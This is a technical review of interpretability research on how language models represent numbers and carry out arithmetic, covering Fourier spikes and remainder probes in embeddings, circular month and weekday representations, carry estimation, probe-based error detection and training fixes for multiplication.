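Each of Llama's MLP neurons multiplies two readings of the hidden state, so it avoids the limit on neurons that only add their inputs. In questions about the time, one neuron's first reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The product is large only when both conditions hold, in which case the sum also leaves a remainder of 1.

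This neuron follows a narrow rule of the kind Nikankin and colleagues describe. It also contributes one vector in the plane of the period-5 circle, and the vectors from all the neurons in its group add up to a vector that points to the correct angle. At least in this layer, the rules are parts of a systematic calculation. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons with period 2, some of the probability moved to neighbouring answers of the opposite parity.

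Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forward, and they did not work out how Llama converts 14 to February. Their result still shows that a clear circle in a model's hidden states need not be the one the model uses to calculate.

### Carries in long sums

All these models read and write 95 as one token. A model with single-digit tokens writes a sum one digit at a time from the left, so it must compute whether there will be a carry before writing the digits that cause it. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen3 4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

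In the last layer, the hidden states formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write. Within each cluster, they were grouped by whether the carry was 0, 1 or 2. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. If $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on, the carry potential is

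$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots$$

In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so $\Phi$ for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6.

Errors occurred mainly when $\Phi$ was close to a whole number, as expected if the model's estimate of $\Phi$ is slightly noisy. A noise level of about 0.05 fitted the error rates with an R² of 0.80. With that much noise, the model should get the carry wrong about 34% of the time when $\Phi$ is 0.98, about 2% when it is 0.90 and almost never when it is 0.5. Claude's addition has a similar weak point because it also combines an exact digit with a rough estimate.

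To test this, Wen and colleagues moved hidden states along the direction from one carry to the next. This changed the digit the model was about to write, and states near a threshold had to be moved less. They also calculated each digit from two probes, one for the column sum and one for $\Phi$, and got 86.7% of the digits right. The carry was the main source of error, since replacing its estimate with the true value raised accuracy to 96.0%, while doing the same for the column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

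Wen and colleagues say that the clusters for 0 and 9 lie far apart, not side by side as they would on a circle, and that this prevents errors that wrap around from one to the other. This is weak evidence against circles, because the clusters are in the last layer, where the model chooses the next token, and any circles used for the addition could lie in earlier layers. The claim about errors is also hard to reconcile with their own formula, in which a false carry into a column that adds up to 9 turns the 9 into a 0.

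## Why some remainders can be read and others cannot

Language models add with waves of periods 2, 5 and 10, whereas small networks trained on addition mod 113 learn different frequencies in every run. Fu and colleagues found spikes at these three periods in the number embeddings of every language-trained system they tested, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, other language models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and the older word vectors GloVe and FastText. Even counts of how often each number occurs in the training text have the same spikes. But a linear classifier could read the remainders from only some of the systems.

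### Spikes from round numbers

The spikes in the list of frequencies come from a preference for round numbers. Woodin, Winter and colleagues counted 14,819 uses of 100 in 100 million words of British English, but only 881 of 99 and 429 of 101 (*Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, 2023). In their statistical model, being a multiple of 10 makes a number about 12 times as common as other numbers of its size, while being a multiple of 5 adds only about 6%. *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web* describes a similar preference on web pages.

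This habit alone is enough to produce all the spikes. A list with a 1 at every multiple of 10 and a 0 everywhere else has equal power at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. Four of these are the periods Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL.

A model can learn the spikes without learning any arithmetic. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer on text in which they replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is. The embeddings still had the usual spikes, but a linear probe could not read any remainders from them. Knowing which numbers are round doesn't help much in predicting the last digit. A probe that recognised every multiple of 10 below 1,000 and guessed the same digit for all other numbers would be right 20% of the time, a kappa of 11%.

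### Even and odd on a number line

A remainder can affect the spectrum and still be unreadable. Suppose each number's embedding is just the number itself, and a linear classifier has to separate even from odd. The classifier can only choose a threshold and label everything on one side even and everything on the other side odd.

From 0 to 9, the even numbers average 4 and the odd numbers average 5. But the best threshold classifies only 6 of the 10 correctly, for instance by calling 0 even and all the others odd. From 0 to 99, the best threshold classifies 51 of the 100 correctly.

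| Integers | Mean of evens | Mean of odds | Power at period 2 | Variance within each class | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 8 | 6 of 10 |
| 0–99 | 49 | 50 | 25 | 833 | 51 of 100 |
| 0–999 | 499 | 500 | 250 | 83,333 | 501 of 1,000 |

As the list gets longer, the power at period 2 increases while accuracy falls toward chance.

The plain line has no spike at period 2, since the power there is no higher than at neighbouring periods. Moving every odd number up by half a unit creates a spike. For 0 to 99, this raises the power at period 2 from 25 to about 56 and leaves it at 25 for the neighbouring periods. The numbers stay in the same order, so the best threshold still classifies only 51 of the 100 numbers correctly as odd or even.

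### What a spike measures

Fu and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any remainder. Sort the $N$ number vectors $\mathbf{x}_n$ into $T$ equal classes by their remainder $r$ mod $T$. Let $\mathbf{d}_r$ be the difference between the average vector of class $r$ and the average of all the vectors, and let $\mathbf{e}_n$ be the difference between $\mathbf{x}_n$ and the average of its own class. The between-class scatter describes how far apart the class averages are, and the within-class scatter describes how widely the members of a class spread around their average:

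$$S_B = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r}\mathbf{d}_r\mathbf{d}_r^{\top} \qquad S_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\mathbf{e}_n\mathbf{e}_n^{\top}$$

The total Fourier power at period $T$ and its fractions depends only on the between-class scatter:

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} P(T/\ell) = N\,\text{tr}(S_B)$$

Here $\text{tr}$ adds up the scatter over all directions. For the integers 0 to 9 on a line, $S_B$ is 0.25 and $\Phi_2$ is 2.5.

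The theorem has two parts:

- If $\Phi_T = 0$, then $S_B = 0$ and no linear probe can find the remainder mod $T$ better than chance.
- For any $T \geq 2$, any power $C$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there are embeddings with $\Phi_T > C$ from which no linear classifier can read the remainder with accuracy above $1/T + \varepsilon$.

A spike is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The proof of the second part places the numbers along a line so that their remainders repeat in the order 0, 1, …, $T-1$. A linear classifier with $T$ classes can cut a line into at most $T$ intervals and gives all the numbers in an interval the same label. It gets one number right in each complete cycle of remainders, and each of the $T-1$ cuts can add at most one more. Its accuracy is therefore at most

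$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{T-1}{N}$$

which is 10.9% for the last digits of 0 to 999.

Fu and colleagues use logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear classifier. It learns nothing when all classes have the same average, but another flat boundary may still beat chance. Suppose 0, 2, 4 and 6 have the values −3, 1, 1 and 1, while 1, 3, 5 and 7 all have the value 0. Both classes average 0, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight numbers correctly. A perfect linear readout does require different averages, because the average of points on one side of a flat boundary is also on that side.

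How well a probe can separate the classes depends on how the two kinds of scatter compare along the best direction $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\max_{\mathbf{v}}\ \frac{\mathbf{v}^{\top}S_B\,\mathbf{v}}{\mathbf{v}^{\top}S_W\,\mathbf{v}}$$

The Fourier spectrum doesn't contain this ratio, because it adds up the power over all entries of the vector and so loses the directions.

### Which signals in the text matter

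To find out what makes remainders readable, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, changing one property of the data at a time. The spikes were nearly the same in every version, but the probe results were not:

| Training data | Kappa for mod 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2% |
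| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8% |
| Every number replaced at random | chance |

In the swapped version, each text keeps its words but gets numbers that appeared consecutively in other documents. Numbers that tend to follow one another still do, but they no longer fit the words around them. The fall from 85.4% to 28.8% shows that the surrounding words carry much of the information about a number's last digit.

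Other numbers in the text also help. To test this, the researchers left the text unchanged but restricted attention so that the model could not relate one number to another. Kappa was then 45.0%, and it rose as they let more numbers interact. Longer windows also helped, but they contain more numbers, so the two effects overlap.

When Fu and colleagues finetuned the original model to add six- and nine-digit numbers, it learned faster than the model trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. Readable remainders may be the reason, but random replacement also removes most of the information in the text about a number's size.

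### Architecture and optimizer

The network's design matters too. Fu and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the same text, including two modern recurrent networks, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. They also compared two optimizers (the procedures that adjust the weights during training), the widely used AdamW and the newer Muon.

| Network | Kappa for mod 10, Muon | Kappa for mod 10, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
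| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | – | chance |

Neither optimizer is always better. Word2vec, trained on the same text, reached 29.3%.

The LSTM has more power at period 10 and its fractions than the transformer does, yet its best ratio of between-class to within-class scatter is about a hundredth of the transformer's. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the raw number frequencies, so it seems to have learned little about numbers except how common they are. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference.

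Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as transformers do, raised the LSTM's kappa from chance to 85% for mod 2 and 39% for mod 10. Processing text one token at a time therefore does not by itself prevent remainders from being read. The residual connections also made the within-class scatter more even, reducing the ratio between its widest and narrowest directions from 8,569 to 1,048.

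In the transformer, Fourier power and probe accuracy rose together throughout training, without the sudden jump seen in grokking.

### Addition as a second source

A network can also learn readable remainders from arithmetic alone if its numbers take up several tokens. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on additions of numbers with up to nine digits, using Llama 3's three-digit tokens. Kappa was nearly perfect for mod 2, 5 and 10 with both optimizers. On additions where each number and the sum fit in a single token, kappa stayed near chance.

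The difference comes from what the network has to compute for each token. In 375842 + 268419 = 644261, the last token of the answer is 261, because 842 + 419 = 1261. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the tokens at position $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is the carry, 0 or 1, the answer token is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

Every answer token is therefore a remainder mod 1000, which determines the remainders mod 2, 5 and 10. These networks use the same table for input embeddings and output scores, so learning to produce the right remainders directly changes the embeddings.

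With single-token numbers, no sum exceeds 999, so the training data would be the same if the task were addition mod 1000 or mod 1111. Nothing in the data makes one period a better fit than another. The spikes varied with the optimizer and the random initialization. One of the networks trained with AdamW learned to add new pairs, so its method doesn't need remainders mod 2, 5 or 10 to be readable from the embeddings.

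The researchers also trained networks on six-digit addition with two different tokenizers. Three-digit tokens again led to readable remainders, and six-digit tokens did not. This comparison is less controlled, because the six-digit tokenizer has up to a million number tokens and the network gets far fewer examples of each.

The periods also depend on the base. Probes perfectly recovered remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 from networks that had learned six-digit addition in base 10. In base 15 the readable remainders were mod 3, 5 and 15, and in base 16 there were none. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. A remainder mod 10 splits into independent remainders mod 2 and mod 5, and one mod 15 splits into remainders mod 3 and mod 5, but 16 has no factors that allow such a split. This explains why the split is possible in bases 10 and 15, but not why a network would learn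 it, given that small networks learn to add mod 113 without one.

### Remainders mod 3, 7 and 9

Fu and colleagues ran the same probe on the embeddings of eight pretrained models. Kappa for mod 2 and mod 5 was above 98% in all of them. The other remainders varied far more:

| Model | Mod 3 | Mod 4 | Mod 7 | Mod 8 | Mod 9 | Mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −3.5% | 64.5% | −9.4% | 36.9% | −6.9% | 99.9% |
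| GPT-2 XL | −10.4% | 77.6% | −12.8% | 32.0% | −8.7% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.3% | 95.7% | −7.1% | 29.9% | −2.9% | 99.8% |
| Mamba 2.8B | 99.4% | 96.8% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 30.6% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.7% | 98.8% | −10.1% | 53.6% | −1.1% | 99.9% |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 48.5% | 84.0% | −8.1% | 41.4% | 3.3% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 82.0% | −10.2% | 54.5% | 10.5% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.8% | 98.4% | 84.4% | 95.4% | 92.0% | 99.9% |

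Whether a remainder can be read depends largely on how many digits determine it. The remainder mod 2, 5 or 10 depends only on the last digit, mod 4 on the last two, and mod 8 on the last three, while mod 3, 7 and 9 depend on every digit. If an embedding held only a separate circle for each digit, a linear probe would get almost nothing about the remainder mod 3, because it can only add up contributions from the separate digits and the remainder depends on their combination. The embedding needs an additional wave with period 3, 7 or 9 to make the corresponding remainder readable.

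Some of the middling scores reflect information about an easier remainder than the one tested. Knowing only whether a number is even or odd gives a kappa of 33% for mod 4. The 300-million-parameter transformer scored 34.9%, so its probe may have found little beyond parity. Knowing the exact remainder mod 4 would give 43% for mod 8, and four of the eight pretrained models score below that.

A low score also doesn't show that the information is missing. The same 300-million-parameter transformer had a kappa of 85.4% for mod 10 but only 63.5% for mod 5, although the last digit determines the remainder mod 5. Reading the last digit and then reducing it mod 5 would give a kappa of at least 84%. A direct probe for mod 5 has to put 2 and 7 in the same class, although they sit on opposite sides of a circle of ten digits. No flat boundary separates such a pair from the other eight digits, so the direct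 probe needs a wave of period 5.

Several scores for mod 7 are well below chance. GPT-2 XL's −12.8% corresponds to an accuracy of about 3%, whereas guessing would give 14%. A likely reason is that a number's embedding resembles those of numbers that differ from it by 1, 10 or 100. For 375, these are 374, 376, 365, 385, 275 and 475, whose remainders mod 7 are 3, 5, 1, 0, 2 and 6. The only remainder missing is 4, which is the remainder of 375. A probe that generalises from similar embeddings will therefore usually be wrong.

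DeepSeek-V3 is the exception, scoring 84.4% for mod 7 and 92.0% for mod 9. It has 671 billion parameters, while the other models in the comparison have at most 8 billion, so its size could explain these scores, but so could its training data. Among the smaller models, larger ones don't reliably score higher. Mamba 2.8B scores 99.4% for mod 3, about twice the score of the larger Falcon-Mamba 7B.

The researchers also probed hidden states for numbers up to 999,999, which span two or three tokens. At the last token, in a middle layer, kappa was 88–99% for mod 1000 and close to zero for mod 7. In a six-digit number, Llama's last token already contains the last three digits, so the high scores for mod 1000 don't show that the models had combined the tokens. Computing the remainder mod 7 would require both tokens.

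### Circles and lines from word statistics

Fu and colleagues' experiments identify the signals that matter, but they don't explain why a network turns such signals into waves. The proof by Karkada and colleagues does, at least for words such as the months. It starts from how often words occur near each other. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur together, they define

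$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance predicts. Word2vec and similar methods learn vectors whose products approximate this table, so that $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j \approx M_{ij}$.

Suppose that for two months the value depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that $M_{ij} = C(i-j)$. Multiplying the table by a wave that makes $k$ turns a year gives

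$$\sum_{j} C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12} = \lambda_k\cos\frac{2\pi ki}{12} \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_{d} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}$$

The wave comes back unchanged except for its size, and the same is true of the sine. The table is therefore a sum of such waves, and the vectors that reproduce it have the form

$$\mathbf{w}_i = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{12}}\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos\tfrac{4\pi i}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin\tfrac{4\pi i}{12},\ \ldots\right)$$

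Because $C$ falls off smoothly with distance, $\lambda_1$ is the largest, and the two strongest directions show the months in a circle.

Real text fits the assumption fairly well. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* reports that, in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, how far apart two months are in the year explains 87% of the variance in how often they occur together. The predicted month vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the real ones, compared with 0.35 when the months are shuffled.

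The same principle that arranges months in a circle arranges years along a line, because years don't wrap around and their waves need not complete whole turns. If co-occurrence fades slowly with distance, the strongest wave makes only about half a turn between the earliest year and the latest, so it rises almost steadily and works as a number line. Shorter waves add ripples to this line.

Real data also departs from the symmetry. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which many Wikipedia articles discuss. In Gemma 2 2B, years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar hidden states. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to the model's single-digit tokens.

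Karkada and colleagues erased all the co-occurrences between months from their table, and the month embeddings still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words supply the missing information, since "ski" occurs more often near December than near August. Similarly, Fu and colleagues' transformer learned a good deal about last digits from the surrounding words when it saw only one number at a time.

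Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, obtained the months circle with a network that compresses a list of the words in a passage and then reconstructs it. Related words, such as "December" and "Christmas", get similar vectors because each helps the network reconstruct the other. In a simplified version with 12 features, the circle disappeared once the network had enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

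### Weekdays and months in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched language models for such circles without deciding in advance which ones to look for. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large set, and then grouped similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some groups represented the weekdays or months in order around a circle.

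A model can have a clear circle and still be unable to calculate with it. On questions such as "Two days from Monday is", GPT-2 got 8 of 49 right for weekdays and 10 of 144 for months, about as many as it would get by guessing. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle affects the answer. At the token for the starting day or month, they moved the hidden state to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of it with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state, so the models use the circle to identify the starting day or month. They may not find the answer by moving around the circle, however. Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition instead.

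Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously, because "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a clock time shifted a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by a similar amount. Pushing the hidden state along the circle toward the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

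Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate weekday states, with nothing meaningful between them. Small changes near one of the seven points have little effect on later layers, while the same changes between two points have a large effect. In the plane of the circle, 96% of the variance is between days rather than within them, so a linear classifier can easily tell the days apart.

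## Sums, carries and partial products within one calculation

A weekday or a number in a question has its own token, so a researcher can probe that token's vector for it. The sum of two numbers has no token until the model writes the answer, and a carry usually has none at all. To read such a quantity, a researcher first has to find the token position and layer at which the network computes it.

### From the two numbers to their sum

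Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used patching to locate the result of a calculation. They asked GPT-J questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?", covering all four operations and numbers up to 300. They took the output of a single attention or MLP block at one token, patched it into a run on a question with different numbers, and measured how far the probabilities shifted toward the first question's answer.

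At the tokens of the two numbers, only the first MLP had a large effect. At the last token of the question, the attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 had large effects.

A block can affect the model's answer because its output contains the two numbers or because it contains their sum. To find out which, Stolfo and colleagues paired questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If a block's output contains only the sum, replacing it with the output from the paired question should change nothing. The last-token MLPs in the second half of the network had accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect, measured on a logarithmic scale. With equal answers, their share fell to 4.4%, while the effect of attention hardly changed. So attention brings the two numbers to the last token, and the late MLPs there produce the result.

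The same test gave similar results in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA finetuned for arithmetic. The late MLPs' share was only 8.7% when GPT-J had to repeat a number from the question and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact, so their large role is specific to calculation. When the two answers were equal, the largest remaining MLP effects came from layers 14 to 18. This fits Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that GPT-J's neurons do not respond mainly to the sum until layer 19.

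### What each layer would answer

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, compared a model that can add with one that mostly can't. GPT-NeoX-20B correctly answered 97% of additions with results below 100 and 79% of those with results up to 520. GPT-2 XL got 8% and 0% right. The researchers applied the logit lens to the last token after every attention block and every MLP.

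In GPT-NeoX, one of the question's numbers often became the highest-scoring token right after an attention block, on average at about layer 21, but never after an MLP. For larger sums, the correct answer began to score well around layers 35 to 40 but scored highest only in the last layer, 44. For small sums, it scored highest by about layer 33. In GPT-2 XL, the highest-scoring tokens were much the same after attention blocks as after MLPs. The highest-scoring number got closer to the correct answer in the middle-to-late layers, then moved away from it.

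Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a division of labour between attention and MLPs appears crucial for arithmetic. Two models are too few to establish this, especially as GPT-2 XL is far smaller than the other. A more informative test would compare GPT-2 XL before and after finetuning like that of Zhou and colleagues, which made the model almost perfect at addition.

The logit lens also misses anything that isn't yet in the form of an output token. In 64% of GPT-NeoX's larger sums, only one of the two numbers being added ever ranked first in the lens's output, although the model needs both to compute the sum.

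A trained probe can find the result in an earlier layer than the logit lens. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used both methods on Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for each three-digit sum. From layer 19, a linear classifier could distinguish the sums from 500 to 509 almost perfectly. The logit lens first ranked the correct sum highest between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30. The classifier's task was easy, because those ten sums differ only in their last digit. Probes for the individual digits of any three-digit sum became reliable only after layer 28.

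Models with single-digit tokens also have to store the digits they haven't written yet. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) looked for the second digit of results such as 52 in the hidden state from which Gemma 4 12B predicts the first. In layer 43 of 48, they trained 22 directions so that exchanging this part of the hidden state between two questions would exchange the answers. Nine of these are the directions the output table uses to choose among the ten digits. The other 13 hardly affect the first digit. But when two results shared a first digit, as 52 and 57 do, exchanging only those 13 changed the second digit to the other question's in 77.6% of cases, so the model has the whole result before it writes any of it.

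Waves describe this hidden state poorly. The 11 most wave-like directions produced only 23% of the full effect in Gemma 4, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

### The right digit behind a wrong answer

Sun and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B got 3,329 of 319,972 three-digit additions wrong, or about 1%. The hundreds digit, which the model writes first, was incorrect in all but one of those wrong answers.

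Sun and colleagues probed for the hundreds digit at the equals sign. They chose 800 additions, about half of which the model answers incorrectly, and held out 30% of the 800 for testing. In the last layers, a small MLP was about 92% accurate at reading the digit the model was about to write, no better than the simpler linear classifier and circular probe.

They then trained the same kinds of probe to predict the correct digit instead, and all but linear regression again reached more than 90% accuracy. The model was wrong on about half of these questions, so a probe that could read only the model's answer would be right only about half the time. The hidden state must therefore contain more information about the correct sum than the model's answer does.

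The probe might instead read the two numbers and do the addition itself. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 5, where MLP probes could already read every digit of both numbers with 88–100% accuracy. If the probes were adding, they should also have recovered the correct sum there, but they could read it well only in the late layers. Sun and colleagues think the probes are more likely refining partial, noisy information that the model fails to use fully than reading a clean second copy of the right answer.

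### Detecting and correcting mistakes

If one probe reads the digit the model will write and another reads the correct digit, a disagreement between them signals an error. Sun and colleagues built detectors this way and also trained an MLP to predict errors directly. Most of the detectors were more than 90% accurate in the late layers, and the best were close to 95%. The results were similar for subtraction, for numbers of up to five digits and in another small model, Phi-3.

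These figures come from a test set in which about half the answers are wrong. In ordinary use, Gemma 2 2B gets only 1% of such sums wrong, so most warnings would be false. A detector that misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would raise about five false alarms for every mistake it caught.

The detectors also work on written reasoning. Sun and colleagues took addition-only word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems, replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones, and had the model write each step as an equation. On these equations, detectors trained only on bare sums were right about 85% of the time, almost as often as detectors trained on the equations themselves. When the model could phrase its reasoning freely, the best detector was right 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In both tests, the text contained the numbers for each step,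 so the model didn't have to keep unwritten results from one step to the next.

Finally, they used a detector to correct mistakes. Out of 685 steps, it flagged 178 wrong ones and 22 correct ones. After each flagged step, they added a remark such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the calculation. This corrected at most 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. Telling the model that the step was definitely wrong corrected only 16 and made one correct step wrong. So even when a probe can read the correct digit, the model usually can't produce it on a second attempt.

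### Column sums and carries

To multiply 23 by 17 on paper, we multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other. This gives four partial products: 3 × 7 = 21, 2 × 7 = 14, 3 × 1 = 3 and 2 × 1 = 2. A column sum is the total of the partial products that belong to the same column of the answer. We then add the carry from the column to the right to get the running sum. Its last digit goes into the answer, and the rest is the carry into the next column.

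| Column | Partial products | Column sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3 × 7 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Tens | 2 × 7 and 3 × 1 | 17 | 2 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 2 × 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The answer is 391. In general, if $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, the column sum $s_k$, running sum $\hat{c}_k$, digit $c_k$ and outgoing carry $r_k$ are

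$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j \qquad \hat{c}_k = s_k + r_{k-1} \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10 \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

In addition there are no partial products, and the column sum simply adds up the digits in the column.

Wen and colleagues trained probes for most of these quantities on Qwen3 4B's sums of three ten-digit numbers. They probed the last layer as the model was about to write a digit in the middle of the answer. Kappa allows for the different numbers of classes:

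| Quantity | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Digit the model will write | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Last digit of the column sum | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| Incoming carry (0, 1 or 2) | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| Correct digit | 94.9% | 94.3% |
| Incoming carry, from a regression on the carry potential | 92.1% | 88.1% |
| Whether the model's digit is correct | 82.4% | 64.8% |

Probes can read the column sum almost as easily as the model's own output, but whether the digit is correct is by far the hardest thing for them to read. Wen and colleagues explain that hidden states change gradually between right and wrong answers, so a probe has no sharp boundary to find.

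They also used the column sum and carry potential to correct errors. If the digit that the model was about to write didn't fit these two readings, they replaced it with the digit calculated from the readings, allowing some leeway when the carry potential was near a threshold. This corrected 30% of the wrong digits, preserved 98% of the right ones and raised accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. Asking the model to try again, as Sun and colleagues did, corrected only 0.08% of the wrong digits. The readings from Qwen evidently contain information that the model can't use when it repeats the calculation.

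In Llama 3 8B, Yan's probes could read the carries in three-digit additions almost perfectly by layer 19, the same layer at which sums within a narrow range became readable. A person adding on paper has to work out the carry before the digit it affects, but the probe results don't clearly show that order in the model. The model also may not use a carry that a probe can read. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, could read carries from Olmo 3 7B but could not reliably change the answer by altering them.

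### Why ordinary training fails at multiplication

In a product of two four-digit numbers, the units digit depends on one partial product, while the thousands column is the sum of four partial products and the carry from the hundreds column. That sum can reach 350, which gives a carry of 35. The middle digits of the answer are therefore the hardest to compute.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* examined networks with two layers and four attention heads per layer, which write the product from the units digit upward. After ordinary training on 80,800 products, one of these networks got fewer than 1% of new products entirely right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one quickly and the hundreds digit later, but never learned the four in between. A 12-layer network did no better.

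Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, observed a similar order in a one-layer network trained on addition, which learned the units digit first. The network's progress was most erratic on sums in which one carry triggers another.

The small multiplication network reached 100% accuracy with a method called implicit chain-of-thought. At first, the training examples included the written intermediate steps. The researchers then removed a few more tokens from these steps in each pass through the data until only the question and the answer remained, so the network had to do the steps internally.

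In the successful network, attention heads in the first layer each attend to a pair of digits, one from each number, and store information about the pair at an earlier token. Just before the network outputs a digit, heads in the second layer retrieve the pairs used to compute that digit's column. The researchers inferred this from the attention patterns and did not probe for the partial products.

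The results of a probe for a partial product would be easy to misread. Suppose a vector contains two random digits, each along its own direction, and the network hasn't multiplied them. Linear regression on the vector can still explain 83% of the variance in their product, because the product is usually large when the digits are large. The remaining 17% depends on how the two digits combine.

The researchers probed for the running sum, which determines the digit and the next carry, by fitting a linear regression to the hidden state in the second layer, after attention and before the MLP. For the middle digits, the probe's average error was much smaller in the network that had learned to multiply than in the one that hadn't, but even an error of one gives the wrong digit.

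They then trained the small network in the ordinary way but added a penalty for running sums that were hard to read. For each of two attention heads in the second layer, they trained a linear readout $\mathbf{w}_h$ along with the network:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_{h}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(\mathbf{w}_h\cdot\mathbf{z}_{h,k} - \hat{c}_k\right)^2$$

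Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for wrong digits, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $\mathbf{z}_{h,k}$ is the output of head $h$ when the network is about to write digit $k$. Accuracy rose from less than 1% to 99% without any written steps in the training data. The network was therefore already large enough, but ordinary training had produced a solution that ignored some of the digits it needed. The penalty is specific to this task because the researchers had to know the right intermediate quantity and supply its value for every column.

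### Carries on a ring

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found that putting a space between the digits was a simpler remedy. They trained six-layer networks on a million products of numbers with up to four digits, and had them write the answer from left to right without intermediate steps. Three training runs with spaces reached 89%, 80% and 78% accuracy, while a single run without spaces reached 1%.

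Each space comes just before a digit of the answer, so the network predicts that digit from the hidden state at the space. Without spaces, the hidden state at one digit must both represent that digit and predict the next. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that spaces help by separating these two jobs. They have not tested this explanation against others, such as the extra computation that any added token allows.

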